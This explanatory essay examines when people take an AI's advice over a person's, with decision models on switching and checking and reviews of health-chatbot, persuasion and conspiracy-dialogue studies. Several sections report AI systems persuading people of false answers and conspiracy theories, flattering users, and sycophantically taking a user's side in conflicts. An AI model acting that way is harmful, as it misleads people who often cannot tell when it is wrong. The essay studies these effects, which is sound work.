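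The way people talk about AI may also draw attention away from its makers. Everett and colleagues warn that describing an AI system as trustworthy can shift responsibility from the developers to the system. Design can have a similar effect. When Penn State announced the credit card experiment, Sundar suggested that developers could increase trust by making clear that a system is a machine with "no human in the loop". He also warned that the people running a machine might have ulterior motives even if the machine has none. A design that hides those people could therefore encourage the machine heuristic when users have most reason to be suspicious.

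Users do worry about trusting companies with private information. KFF found that 77 per cent of adults were concerned about the privacy of medical information that people give to AI tools, including 65 per cent even of those who had entered their own. A patient can therefore distrust a company with her test results and still accept its assistant's explanation of them.

Reminding people of the interests behind an assistant can make it less persuasive. In the experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), about 1,500 people discussed public policies with a chatbot that tried to persuade them. Some saw a label identifying it as AI, some saw a notice disclosing its persuasive intent, and a control group saw neither. The notice reduced persuasion. The AI label could add little information, because 98 per cent of the control group already knew they had been talking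 to a chatbot.

The notice told people what the chatbot was trying to do. A reminder of who made it might not have the same effect, because most ChatGPT users presumably know that a company runs it, just as the control group knew they were talking to AI. A more informative test would tell some users only the company's name and others how the company could profit from the advice. If only the information about profit made a difference, people would seem to know that a company runs the chatbot but overlook its motives.

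## When is it reasonable to take an AI's advice over a person's?

It is reasonable to take an AI's advice over a person's when the user would be right more often with the AI. Distrust of the person helps the user judge only that person's advice, because a doctor's carelessness doesn't make an assistant any more accurate. How often the user would be right with the AI is hard to estimate. An AI working alone has diagnosed difficult simulated cases far better than doctors, but members of the public who consulted chatbots did far worse than the same chatbots did alone.

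### Choosing whom to ask

Let *h* be how often the person's advice is right for this user, and *a* how often the user is right when working with the AI. The user benefits from switching to the AI if *a* is greater than *h*. The numbers in the examples below are invented, except those taken from studies.

Suppose the exhausted patient's doctor is right 80 per cent of the time, and the patient would be right 75 per cent of the time using the assistant. After the bad appointment, she believes the doctor is right only 55 per cent of the time. She therefore expects switching to the assistant to give her 20 more correct answers per 100, when it would actually give her 5 fewer.

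Now suppose the doctor is biased against patients like her, and this has lowered *h* to 0.60. The same switch gains her 15 correct answers per 100. She may feel equally let down in both cases, so she can't tell which one she is in from how let down she feels. Even if she is right about the doctor, switching only helps if the AI is more accurate than he is. If *h* is 0.60 and *a* is only 0.50, switching loses her 10 correct answers per 100.

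Suppose five doctors in six are careful and right 85 per cent of the time, while the sixth is careless and right 55 per cent of the time. Her best estimate of *h* before meeting her doctor is then 0.80. Suppose also that careless doctors brush off 60 per cent of their patients and careful ones 20 per cent. If her doctor brushes her off, the chance that he is careless rises from 17 to about 38 per cent, and her estimate of *h* should fall to about 0.74. Lowering it to 0.55 would mean she was certain he was careless, when careful doctors sometimes brush patients off too.

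### Deciding whether to check

Once she has an answer from the assistant, she still has to decide whether to check it. Suppose acting on a wrong answer loses her 10 units of money, time or health, while a check uses 1 unit and catches every error. If *a* is actually 0.75, a quarter of her answers are wrong, so a check saves her 2.5 units on average and is well worth doing. But if she believes *a* is 0.95, she expects a check to save only 0.5 units, so she skips it and ends up an average of 1.5 units worse off per decision than if she had checked.

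In general, a check that catches every error is worthwhile when *a* is below 1 − *c*/*L*, where *c* is the loss from checking and *L* is the loss from a wrong answer. Here that threshold is 0.90. If the loss from a wrong answer is 1,000, as it might be for chest pain, the threshold is 0.999, and she should check even if the assistant leaves her right 99 per cent of the time.

The table gives her average cost per decision when the doctor is right 80 per cent of the time and *a* is 0.75.

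| Source of advice | Without a check | With a check |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Assistant | 2.5 | 1.0 |

Wrongly choosing the assistant and failing to check its answers are therefore separate mistakes, and in this example the second causes three times the loss. A patient who wrongly leaves her doctor but checks the assistant's answers does better than one who stays with him and checks nothing. If the doctor's bias had lowered *h* to 0.60, a patient would be right to switch but would still lose 1.5 per decision by not checking.

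Real checks miss some errors. At *a* = 0.75, a check that costs 1 must catch 40 per cent of them to break even. Asking the same assistant whether it is sure may catch fewer, since whatever caused the first error could cause it again.

Distrust can also make checking more expensive. In the survey by Yun and Bickmore, the most popular way to verify health information from the internet was to ask a healthcare professional, which 40 of 132 people preferred. A patient who no longer believes her doctor has lost that option. If her next best check is a private appointment that costs 3, checking now costs more than the 2.5 it would save. She sensibly skips it, and her average cost rises from 1 to 2.5 per decision because the assistant's mistakes go uncaught, even though her opinion of the assistant hasn't changed.

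### When the doubt is about motives

Carelessness can affect any advice a doctor gives, but a financial motive tends to push the advice toward whatever earns the doctor more. A man whose dentist recommends an expensive crown can consider this difference when deciding how far to trust the recommendation.

Suppose that of 100 patients with a damaged tooth, 50 need a crown and 50 need only a filling. The dentist recommends a crown to everyone who needs one, and also to 20 people who don't. He is right 80 per cent of the time overall, but that includes every case where he recommends a filling and only 50 of the 70 (71 per cent) where he recommends a crown.

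If *a* is 0.75, replacing this dentist with an assistant would lose 5 correct answers per 100. Patients would do better to believe him about fillings and consult the assistant only about crowns. About 82 or 83 of the 100 would then get the right answer, if *a* is still 0.75 for the 70 crown patients. It would be better still to check every crown with a dentist who won't be doing the work, which would prevent the same 20 mistakes as checking all 100 patients, with only 70 checks.

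The assistant may also be biased. If the man mentions that he dreads having a crown, a sycophantic assistant may favour the filling, and *a* would then be lower for the question he is asking it.

### Asking both

The patient can consult both her doctor and the assistant. Suppose she asks each whether she needs a blood test, a yes-or-no question. As before, the doctor is right 80 per cent of the time and she is right 75 per cent of the time with the assistant. How much a second opinion helps depends on whether the two tend to be wrong in the same cases.

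| Outcome | Unrelated errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60% | 70% |
| Only the doctor right | 20% | 10% |
| Only the assistant right | 15% | 5% |
| Both wrong | 5% | 15% |
| Chance that an agreed answer is right | 92% | 82% |
| Average cost of checking only disagreements | 0.85 | 1.65 |

With unrelated errors, an agreed answer is right 92 per cent of the time, above the 90 per cent threshold. She can act on agreed answers and check only when the two disagree, for an average loss of 0.85. With shared errors, the two agree more often (85 per cent of the time instead of 65), but an agreed answer is less likely to be right. Checking only the disagreements would now give an average loss of 1.65, so she should go back to checking everything, for a loss of 1.

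If she never checks, asking both the doctor and the AI gains her nothing. When they disagree, she does best to follow the doctor, who is right more often, so she is right 80 per cent of the time, the same as if she had asked only him.

An AI and a human adviser are likely to make the same errors when both hear the same misleading story. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026, on 60 written cases. In some versions, family or friends played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, this made the odds of a changed recommendation about 12 times as high (95 per cent confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), and most of the changes were towards less urgent care. A patient whose husband insists she is only tired may repeat that to a doctor as well as to an AI.

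The AI and the human adviser may also share a source. *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* describes a small randomised trial in which student teams worked through 18 simulated emergencies. In three of them, every team that used a language model chose the wrong answer, while the other teams' results varied. If the patient's doctor consults the same model she did, his agreement is weak evidence that the model is right.

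The assistant's answer often determines whether a person seeks a second opinion. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites KFF's finding that 41 per cent of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider. A patient who is wrongly reassured may stay at home, so no doctor has a chance to correct the mistake.

### What the Microsoft study measured

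In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36 per cent with textbooks and online references, and 22 per cent without. On a set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and physicians scored 47 per cent.

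Neither 0.83 nor 0.36 is the number a patient needs, though putting them into the model would mean that switching gains 47 correct diagnoses per 100.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how the test worked in an earlier version of the study. MAI-DxO starts with a two- or three-sentence summary of the case. It can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. Within MAI-DxO, one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One of them keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, and another looks for evidence against the leading one. A second language model, the "gatekeeper", has the full case file and reveals only what MAI-DxO asks for.

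This is more realistic than the multiple-choice exams on which earlier medical AI did well. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (The Express Tribune, 2026) quotes Microsoft's Dominic King saying of those exams, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." Still, the gatekeeper is an ideal patient. It answers every reasonable question accurately, in clinical language, and supplies any test result on request. In one case, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. MAI-DxO asked directly whether he had, and the gatekeeper confirmed it. A real patient might have denied it, and someone consulting an AI at home can't order the blood test that proved it.

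The physicians' 36 per cent is just as far from the patient's *h*. The journal chooses cases for their difficulty, and none of the patients were healthy. The physicians in the earlier version were all generalists, who might normally refer such patients to a specialist. A family doctor is presumably right far more often about ordinary tiredness. So the study is strong evidence that AI can reason well about medicine, but it doesn't show how well a member of the public would do with a chatbot.

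### What happens when patients do the asking

Bean and colleagues (2026) tested language models on medical scenarios in a study with 1,298 members of the public. Working alone, the models identified the right condition in 94.9 per cent of the scenarios, but people using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5 per cent (summarised in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026).

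Someone who saw only the first figure would conclude, as the patient who skipped the check did, that *a* is about 0.95. If *a* is really 0.345, a check that costs 1 would save her 6.55, so skipping it leaves her 5.55 worse off per decision.

Part of the gap may arise because patients don't know which facts matter. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, in which the referral letter and the doctor's questions were enough to reach the final diagnosis in 66 cases. Doctors learn to ask those questions, but a chatbot that doesn't ask them leaves the patient to guess what to mention.

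In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested three commercial models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with four scripted patients. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model gave home-care advice in its first reply, before the patient had answered any questions. One patient wrote that she was throwing up and that it might be food poisoning. She later said she had diabetes and had skipped her insulin, which suggested a life-threatening complication. None of the models had asked about long-term illness or regular medication in its first reply, so a patient who stopped reading there would have treated herself for food poisoning. The models did better once they had the facts, and corrected eight of the nine dangerous plans that patients mentioned. The test covered only four cases, each run once per model, so it shows that this failure happens but not how often.

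How well patients explain themselves matters too. *VeriSim* (2026) tested two open medical models on simulated patients who communicated either clearly or badly. With the poor communicators, accuracy fell from 78.4 to 62.8 per cent for one model and from 79.2 to 63.1 per cent for the other. These are older models, and newer ones may cope better. But a drop that large could reverse the decision to switch. If a doctor is right 70 per cent of the time with both kinds of patient, switching to either model would help someone who describes her symptoms clearly and harm someone who doesn't. The value of *a* therefore depends on the user as well as the assistant.

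Users can also make up for some of an assistant's errors. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, lay people judged how urgently someone needed care. They did better with a good symptom-checking app than on their own, but no better with ChatGPT. They often ignored wrong advice, especially from ChatGPT, so its mistakes misled them less than they could have.

For a patient who can't get an appointment, the relevant comparison is between an AI's advice and her own unaided judgement. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a systematic review, found that language models were right about how urgently care was needed 58 to 76 per cent of the time, and unaided lay people 47 to 62 per cent. The models seem more accurate, but a patient benefits only if she can get the right answer out of them.

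### Why patients can't easily estimate their own accuracy

An assistant's accuracy varies between medical questions in ways a patient is unlikely to guess. ChatGPT Health recognised classic emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions. Yet Ramaswamy and colleagues found that it underestimated the urgency of 52 per cent of all emergencies in their test, advising some people whose breathing was failing to see a doctor in a day or two. It also recommended more urgent care than necessary in about 65 per cent of the cases people could have treated at home.

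*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) objects that tests like this don't allow a conversation. In ordinary use, the patient answers follow-up questions and the assistant can revise its advice. The paper found that measured accuracy depends on the test's format, although it used general-purpose models rather than ChatGPT Health and doesn't claim that format explains all the failures. The objection is fair, but conversation doesn't always help. People in Bean and colleagues' trial could talk freely to the models and still did much worse than the models alone.

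An assistant designed to interview patients might do better. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study in which physicians watched every conversation. They never had to stop one for safety reasons, although they corrected or added to as many as six. Google's parent company funded the study, which took place at one hospital. It had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the patients would have done better with a person. Microsoft's next study should come closer to showing this. According to EconoTimes, patients at a Boston hospital will talk to MAI-DxO themselves, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians.

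Careful reading may not help a patient much in judging an AI's medical answers. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten lay people rated medical answers from several models and gave them all similarly favourable scores. Ten people are too few to settle the matter, but a patient who can't judge an answer by reading it has to check it some other way.

Checking the assistant's answers catches errors and also helps her estimate its accuracy, *a*. Ten correct answers out of ten are about eleven times as likely if *a* is 0.95 (a 60 per cent chance) as if it is 0.75 (under 6 per cent). But the answers she checks have to resemble the one she is about to rely on. Ten correct explanations of blood test results are little evidence that the assistant would recognise an emergency.

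## Do people who turn to AI end up better or worse informed?

People who turn to AI end up better or worse informed depending mainly on whether the AI is right, because they often can't tell when it is wrong. In one set of experiments, an AI that had just argued for four wrong answers was about as persuasive as one that had argued for four right ones, unless participants learned the correct answers as they went. In other experiments, conversations with an AI that used accurate evidence made people doubt conspiracy theories they believed. But when researchers told an AI to promote conspiracy theories, it changed people's minds by about as much.

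None of these experiments both measured distrust of other people and varied whether the AI was right, so they can't show whether people who turn to AI out of distrust are better or worse than others at spotting its mistakes.

### When the AI is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn from experience how far to rely on an AI. Participants in their four preregistered experiments answered 30 questions with two possible answers each, mostly about physics, probability and logic. The questions were deliberately hard. In a trial run, people got 47 per cent of them right, slightly worse than guessing. One question concerned a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. Is it half its day-10 size on day 5 or day 9? (The answer is day 9.)

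Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participants' original answer, to measure how much they now relied on it.

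The 123 students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, 95 per cent switched to the AI's answer if it had been right every time, 80 per cent if it had been right half the time and 61 per cent if it had always been wrong. Experience made a difference, but most of those who had seen the AI fail four times still followed it, even though they had noticed the failures and rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. They may have done so because the researchers had picked a fifth question that students felt very unsure about.

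These conversations made the students more confident without making them better informed. Their average confidence on the fifth question rose from 21 to 76 per cent, while their accuracy went from 51 to 47 per cent. The AI was right about half the time on that question, so students could have improved only by distinguishing its good arguments from its bad ones.

In the second experiment, another 128 students never learned the correct answers. This time the AI's record made no difference. The students switched to its answer 90 per cent of the time if it had always been right and 89 per cent if it had always been wrong.

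The third experiment, with 420 students, was a tougher test of the AI's influence. The final question was one the student had already answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95 per cent, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. Some students had a conversation with it, while others saw only a one-line message claiming that this answer was correct. The table shows how often students gave up their correct answer.

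| Type of advice | Learned the correct answers? | AI had always been right | AI had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line message | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line message | No | 19% | 16% |

The 67 per cent of students were accepting a false answer, though their reliance on a good adviser could look sensible. The AI's good record had made them more likely to believe its one mistake. The difference between 48 and 38 per cent is probably noise (p = .351). Those two groups had only 97 students between them, so the margin of error on the difference is about 20 points either way.

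The AI's one-line recommendations persuaded 17 per cent of students overall, compared with 42 per cent for conversations. If students had deferred to the AI simply because it was a machine (the machine heuristic), the one-line recommendations should have worked nearly as well as the conversations. Most of the AI's influence therefore came from what it said to support its recommendations.

Outside the laboratory, people only sometimes find out whether an assistant's advice was good. The exhausted patient's blood test will show whether she has the thyroid problem the assistant suggested. But if she asks it whether to change jobs, she may never learn how the other choice would have turned out.

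People can sometimes reject false arguments, but mainly on subjects they feel sure about. Jones and colleagues combined conversations from all four experiments, using only those in which the AI's earlier record gave no clue to whether it was right this time. Among participants who were 90 per cent confident in their original answer, the AI was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when it argued for the truth than when it argued for a falsehood. Among those who were 50 per cent confident, the difference was about one point. People mostly ask an assistant about things they don't already know, so they will often be similarly unsure. Confidence is also a poor guide to knowledge, since 45 per cent of the answers that participants gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong.

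### AI advisers and human advisers

In the fourth experiment, American adults recruited online got advice by text from either GPT-5 or another participant, and learned the correct answer each time. They ended up agreeing with the AI in 83 per cent of conversations and with the human in 65 per cent. The human advisers were ordinary participants, not experts, and had to argue for whichever answer the researchers gave them, which about half the time wasn't the one they believed. The AI's typical message was also about four times as long. The result is therefore weak evidence of how an AI would compare with a doctor or a teacher.

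A more persuasive adviser doesn't necessarily leave people better informed. In the final conversation, where the adviser always disagreed with the participant, the AI persuaded people 78 per cent of the time when it was right and 63 per cent when it was wrong. The human advisers persuaded them 65 and 33 per cent of the time. When a question has only two answers, the share of people who end up right is

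accuracy = *qR* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *W*),

where *q* is how often the adviser is right when the two disagree, *R* is the share of people who accept right advice and *W* is the share who accept wrong advice. In this experiment *q* was about 0.5, so about 58 per cent of those who talked to the AI should have ended up right, compared with 66 per cent of those who talked to a person. Both are improvements on the 50 per cent they started with. The difference between them could be chance, but the AI's greater persuasiveness clearly didn't give it an advantage here.

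If the AI were more reliable and *R* and *W* stayed the same, people would do better with it than with an equally accurate human whenever *q* was above about 0.7. At a *q* of 0.9, about 74 per cent of people would end up with the right answer with the AI and 65 per cent with the human, because people reject so much of the human's good advice.

The AI in these experiments had to argue for a randomly chosen answer. An assistant free to give its own answer would probably be right far more often, so in that respect the experiments make AI look worse than it is in ordinary use. Participants also had no money or personal risk at stake, and they might have thought harder about their own health than about sourdough. The first three experiments used psychology students at one American university, and the finding that people didn't learn without feedback comes entirely from those three. All five conversations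 took place in one session, so the experiments can't show what people learn about an assistant over months of use.

### Flattery, warmth and careful thinking

Jones and colleagues also found that when the AI flattered the participant in its first message, its odds of persuading them were about 2.5 times as high. For example, an AI that would otherwise persuade 60 per cent of people would persuade about 79 per cent. But the researchers didn't randomly assign flattery, so the AI may have used it more with people who already seemed likely to agree, although the analysis adjusted for several features of the participant's opening message.

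Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, did randomly vary an assistant's manner, and got a different result. They asked 407 people in the United Kingdom to imagine a city threatened by floods. Experts recommended setting money aside for the risks of a new flood barrier, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. Participants then questioned a GPT-5.4-based assistant, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks.

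The assistant came in four versions, all of which used the same arguments. Its tone was either neutral or warm, and the warm versions added emojis and praise such as "Great question". Its explanations were either general or related to the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

The neutral, general version reduced confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone and personalisation alone each made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive, but the version with both was about as persuasive as the neutral, general one. The researchers suggest that praise and tailoring may have looked like attempts to persuade, or that the personal references may have diluted the arguments.

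This shows that an assistant can change people's minds without charm or personal information. Across the four versions, between 54 and 60 per cent of those who had first approved the experts' budget later rejected it, while only 9.5 per cent of those who had first rejected it later approved it. Flattery may still have had an effect in the other experiments, since praising a question is milder than telling someone that their reasoning is excellent.

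The experiment doesn't show that these people trusted AI over experts, because the assistant spoke last, ended its answers by encouraging them to reconsider, and faced no reply from the experts. A second human expert with the same arguments might have had the same effect, but the experiment didn't test this. The budget question was also designed to have no right answer, so nobody can say whether the participants who switched were better or worse informed afterwards.

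In both sets of experiments, people who thought they knew more weren't harder to sway. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants who reported expertise in physics, logic or probability were no more resistant to the AI's arguments about those subjects. In the flood experiment, people who rated their knowledge of AI more highly trusted the assistant's competence less but were more likely to follow it.

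Enjoying effortful thinking, which psychologists call need for cognition, was more useful. In Jones and colleagues' first three experiments, people who scored one standard deviation higher on this trait were about 4 percentage points less likely to be persuaded by the AI. Because the analysis adjusted for whether the AI was right, it shows that these people changed their minds less often, but not that they were better at spotting false arguments.

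### Noticing that advice is biased

People who choose a machine because they distrust a prejudiced human have particular reason to care whether the machine is prejudiced too. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) tested whether people notice such prejudice. They asked 260 people to select candidates for two jobs with help from what looked like a hiring algorithm that scored each applicant. For some participants, the scores were biased against applicants from an ethnic minority. Participants could change any score they disagreed with.

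About 60 per cent of participants who had seen biased scores hadn't noticed the bias when the researchers asked them directly. People with more negative attitudes towards the affected applicants were more likely to miss it. Yet participants as a group changed the biased scores more than the unbiased ones, correcting some of the unfairness even though most hadn't identified it. In the first of Jones and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, students recognised that an adviser was unreliable but followed it anyway.

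The participants in the hiring experiment could compare applicants side by side, but a woman who asks an assistant about her own symptoms or job prospects sees only one answer and can't easily find out whether the assistant would have answered a man differently.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best evidence that AI can leave people better informed comes from conversations about conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 Americans who believed one. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it in their own words, then rated their belief from 0 to 100. Some then had a three-round conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo that was meant to change their minds and took about eight minutes on average. A control group talked to the AI about an unrelated topic, such as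 whether cats are better than dogs.

Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in one experiment and 12.3 points more in another, or about 20 per cent overall. When the researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again two months later, the effect had hardly changed. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

The AI doesn't seem to have talked people out of their beliefs indiscriminately. About 1 per cent of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control experiments. Their belief in it didn't fall significantly, although the group was too small for a precise estimate.

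In the second experiment, people with less trust in institutions changed their minds less, as did people with less trust in AI. But average belief fell by 7 to 21 points in every subgroup the researchers examined. Distrustful people therefore benefited from an accurate AI, but less than others did.

That is some evidence against deferred trust. If distrust of institutions made people readier to believe an AI, those with the least institutional trust should have changed their minds the most. However, the AI was usually defending an official account of events, and someone who distrusts the government has reason to doubt that account whoever defends it. These people may have been resisting the account more than the AI. A fairer test would use questions on which the authorities have no position.

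Researchers also paid people to have these conversations. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, James Paterson argues that AI could reach young people who no longer trust institutions and draw some of them away from extremism. That would require them to talk, unpaid, to an AI that disagrees with them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand themselves doubt that many committed believers would choose to do so.

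The approach also works on new theories, for which less evidence exists. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within two weeks of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories about these events by about 7 points more than unrelated conversations did. They also worked better than a list of the known facts. After the attempt on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, the AI relied less on facts and more on pointing out how much remained uncertain.

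Giving up a conspiracy theory didn't always mean trusting the authorities more. In the Trump experiment, trust in the official explanation didn't rise significantly, perhaps because there wasn't yet a clear one. In the Kirk experiment, it rose by about 5 points compared with an unrelated conversation, but the difference from the list of facts wasn't significant.

### Does it help that the adviser is an AI?

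People who distrust officials might listen to an AI because they see it as neutral. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested whether this explains the effect by changing one feature of the conversations at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 people in total. The table shows results from the first experiment.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
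| Standard | 10.9 |
| Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Researchers presented it as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI had to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI had to be brief | 13.8 |
| AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence was clearly less effective than the standard one. An AI that openly tries to change someone's mind doesn't look neutral, so apparent neutrality can't explain most of the effect. It could still explain a small part, because the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than 6 or 7 points. In the second experiment, one message tailored to the participant's belief was about 79 per cent as effective as a whole conversation.

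When the researchers combined the second experiment with the two from 2024, they found that each extra point of trust in AI, on a seven-point scale, was associated with an effect about 2 points larger. But even among people with fairly low trust in AI, the conversations reduced belief by 10.7 points more than the control conversations did.

In two other experiments, reported in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI tool and others that they were talking to a human expert. All of them were talking to an AI, which was randomly assigned to use a human-like conversational tone or not. The two labels produced similar results. In PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, Boissin explains that people may resist even strong evidence if they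 distrust its source or associate it with an opposing group. If conspiracy believers distrust human experts in this way, the AI label should have worked better.

In *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs*, belief in health conspiracies fell by about 13 points when participants thought they were talking to a human and by about 7 when they thought they were talking to an AI. This fits the earlier finding that people trust health information less when it carries an AI label. It isn't clear why the two experiments had different results, but people in neither experiment became more open to the evidence because they thought it came from a machine.

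### The same method can mislead

This kind of conversation with an AI can also spread false beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. Of these theories, 91 per cent were false.

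Belief rose by 13.6 points when a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed argued for the theory, and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The ordinary version gave similar results. In a later experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 also moved belief in both directions, by a larger 16 to 25 points. But GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote the theory or argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points even when the model was instructed to raise it.

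Participants could not reliably tell that the AI was misleading them. In the first experiment, they found the AI more collaborative and its arguments stronger when it promoted the theory. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but slightly more after the misleading one (0.52 points compared with 0.37 on a seven-point scale). Someone who judges an assistant by how much a conversation has taught them could therefore trust it more after learning something false.

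Checking each claim wouldn't always have protected users, because the AI could mislead them by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, 5.9 per cent of the claims it made in favour of conspiracies were clearly false. Belief in the conspiracies still rose by 4.6 points, about a third as much as with the unsafeguarded version.

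When participants had a second conversation in which the AI rebutted the falsehoods it had told them in the first, their belief fell below where it had started. But the researchers knew what was false and corrected it immediately. Someone who picks up a false belief from an assistant at home may not hear a rebuttal for months, if ever.

In these experiments, participants who trusted AI more also changed their minds more easily in both directions. This suggests that if distrust of people does raise trust in AI, it would help people whose assistant is accurate and harm people whose assistant isn't. Frequent users of AI were harder to sway in either direction, perhaps because they had seen it make mistakes.

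### The missing test

Jones and colleagues varied whether the AI was right but didn't study distrust of people. The 2024 conspiracy experiments measured trust in institutions, but the AI's claims were almost all true. The experiments on promoting conspiracies varied whether the AI misled participants and measured their trust in AI, which is different from distrust of people.

One experiment could combine these elements. Researchers would first ask participants how much they trust doctors and AI. They would then randomly assign half to consult a careless human adviser and half to consult a careful one. Everyone would then ask an AI several harmless health questions with known answers. The AI would get some right and others wrong, and participants could give up part of a small payment to check any answer before deciding. Nobody would learn the correct answers until the end.

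Another group would get the same advice under the name of an unfamiliar doctor. This would test whether disappointed people are more open to any new adviser, the contrast effect described earlier.

The researchers would need to compare how often each half accepted the AI's right advice and its wrong advice, because overall acceptance rates could hide the most important differences.

| Acceptance of right advice after the careless adviser | Acceptance of wrong advice after the careless adviser | What it would mean |
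|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | Disappointed people rely on AI more, whether or not it is right |
| Higher | The same or lower | They get more from AI without being more easily misled |
| The same | Higher | They are less vigilant and end up worse informed |
| Lower | Lower | Their distrust has spread to AI |
| The same | The same | Distrust affects whom they ask, at most, and not what they believe |

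Deferred trust most naturally predicts the top row, and whether that would be good or bad for people depends on the AI. Suppose people with a careful adviser go on to accept 80 per cent of the AI's right answers and 50 per cent of its wrong ones, while those with a careless adviser accept 90 and 70 per cent. If the questions have two possible answers, the earlier formula applies, with *q* as the share of questions the AI gets right. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, the group with the careless adviser ends up better informed, with 84 per cent correct answers compared with 77. If it is right half the time, that group ends up worse informed, with 60 per cent compared with 65. The two groups would do equally well if the AI were right two-thirds of the time.

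The option to check answers would show whether participants accepted more of them because they were less vigilant. If disappointed participants accepted more wrong answers and paid for fewer checks, they would be scrutinising the AI less. If they paid for just as many checks, the extra errors would have to come from how they judged the answers they didn't check.

Such an experiment would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent in the acceptance of wrong advice, if each person saw one wrong answer. It would need fewer people if each saw several wrong answers. By comparison, each group in Jones and colleagues' third experiment had between 39 and 61 students.

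Letting some participants choose their adviser would also help. In all the experiments described here, the researchers decided who would talk to an AI, but in daily life people decide for themselves. They may be good at judging which questions an AI can answer, in which case experiments that assign everyone to an AI would exaggerate the harm. Or they may turn to an AI when they are upset and in a hurry, and check its answers less than participants in a laboratory do.

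## Can an AI assistant make people trust each other less?

No experiment has directly shown that AI assistants make people trust each other less in everyday life, but some have found related effects. People who discussed a real conflict with an assistant that took their side were more convinced they were right, and less willing to make up, than people whose assistant disagreed. In a three-week experiment, an agreeable assistant left people slightly less satisfied with their social lives than a neutral one did. But researchers who tested whether an agreeable assistant makes people blame the other person more found no effect.

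### The proposed loop

So far, distrust of people has been the possible cause and use of AI the possible effect. If AI use also increased distrust, deferred trust could feed itself. Suppose the exhausted patient complains to her assistant about her sister, who told her that everyone gets tired. The loop would have four steps:

1. The patient describes the argument but leaves out that she started it.
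2. The assistant has only her account and agrees that her sister was uncaring.
3. She trusts her sister less.
4. She takes her next problem to the assistant, and that problem may well be another argument with her sister.

The first step is common enough to matter. An article in TIME describes people who give a chatbot a detailed account of an argument, or paste in a text message and ask what the sender meant. In a Collective Intelligence Project survey of about 1,058 people in 70 countries, 42.8 per cent used AI for emotional support or personal problems at least once a week. Researchers have also tested the other three steps, and the results are weakest for the third.

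### Do assistants take the user's side?

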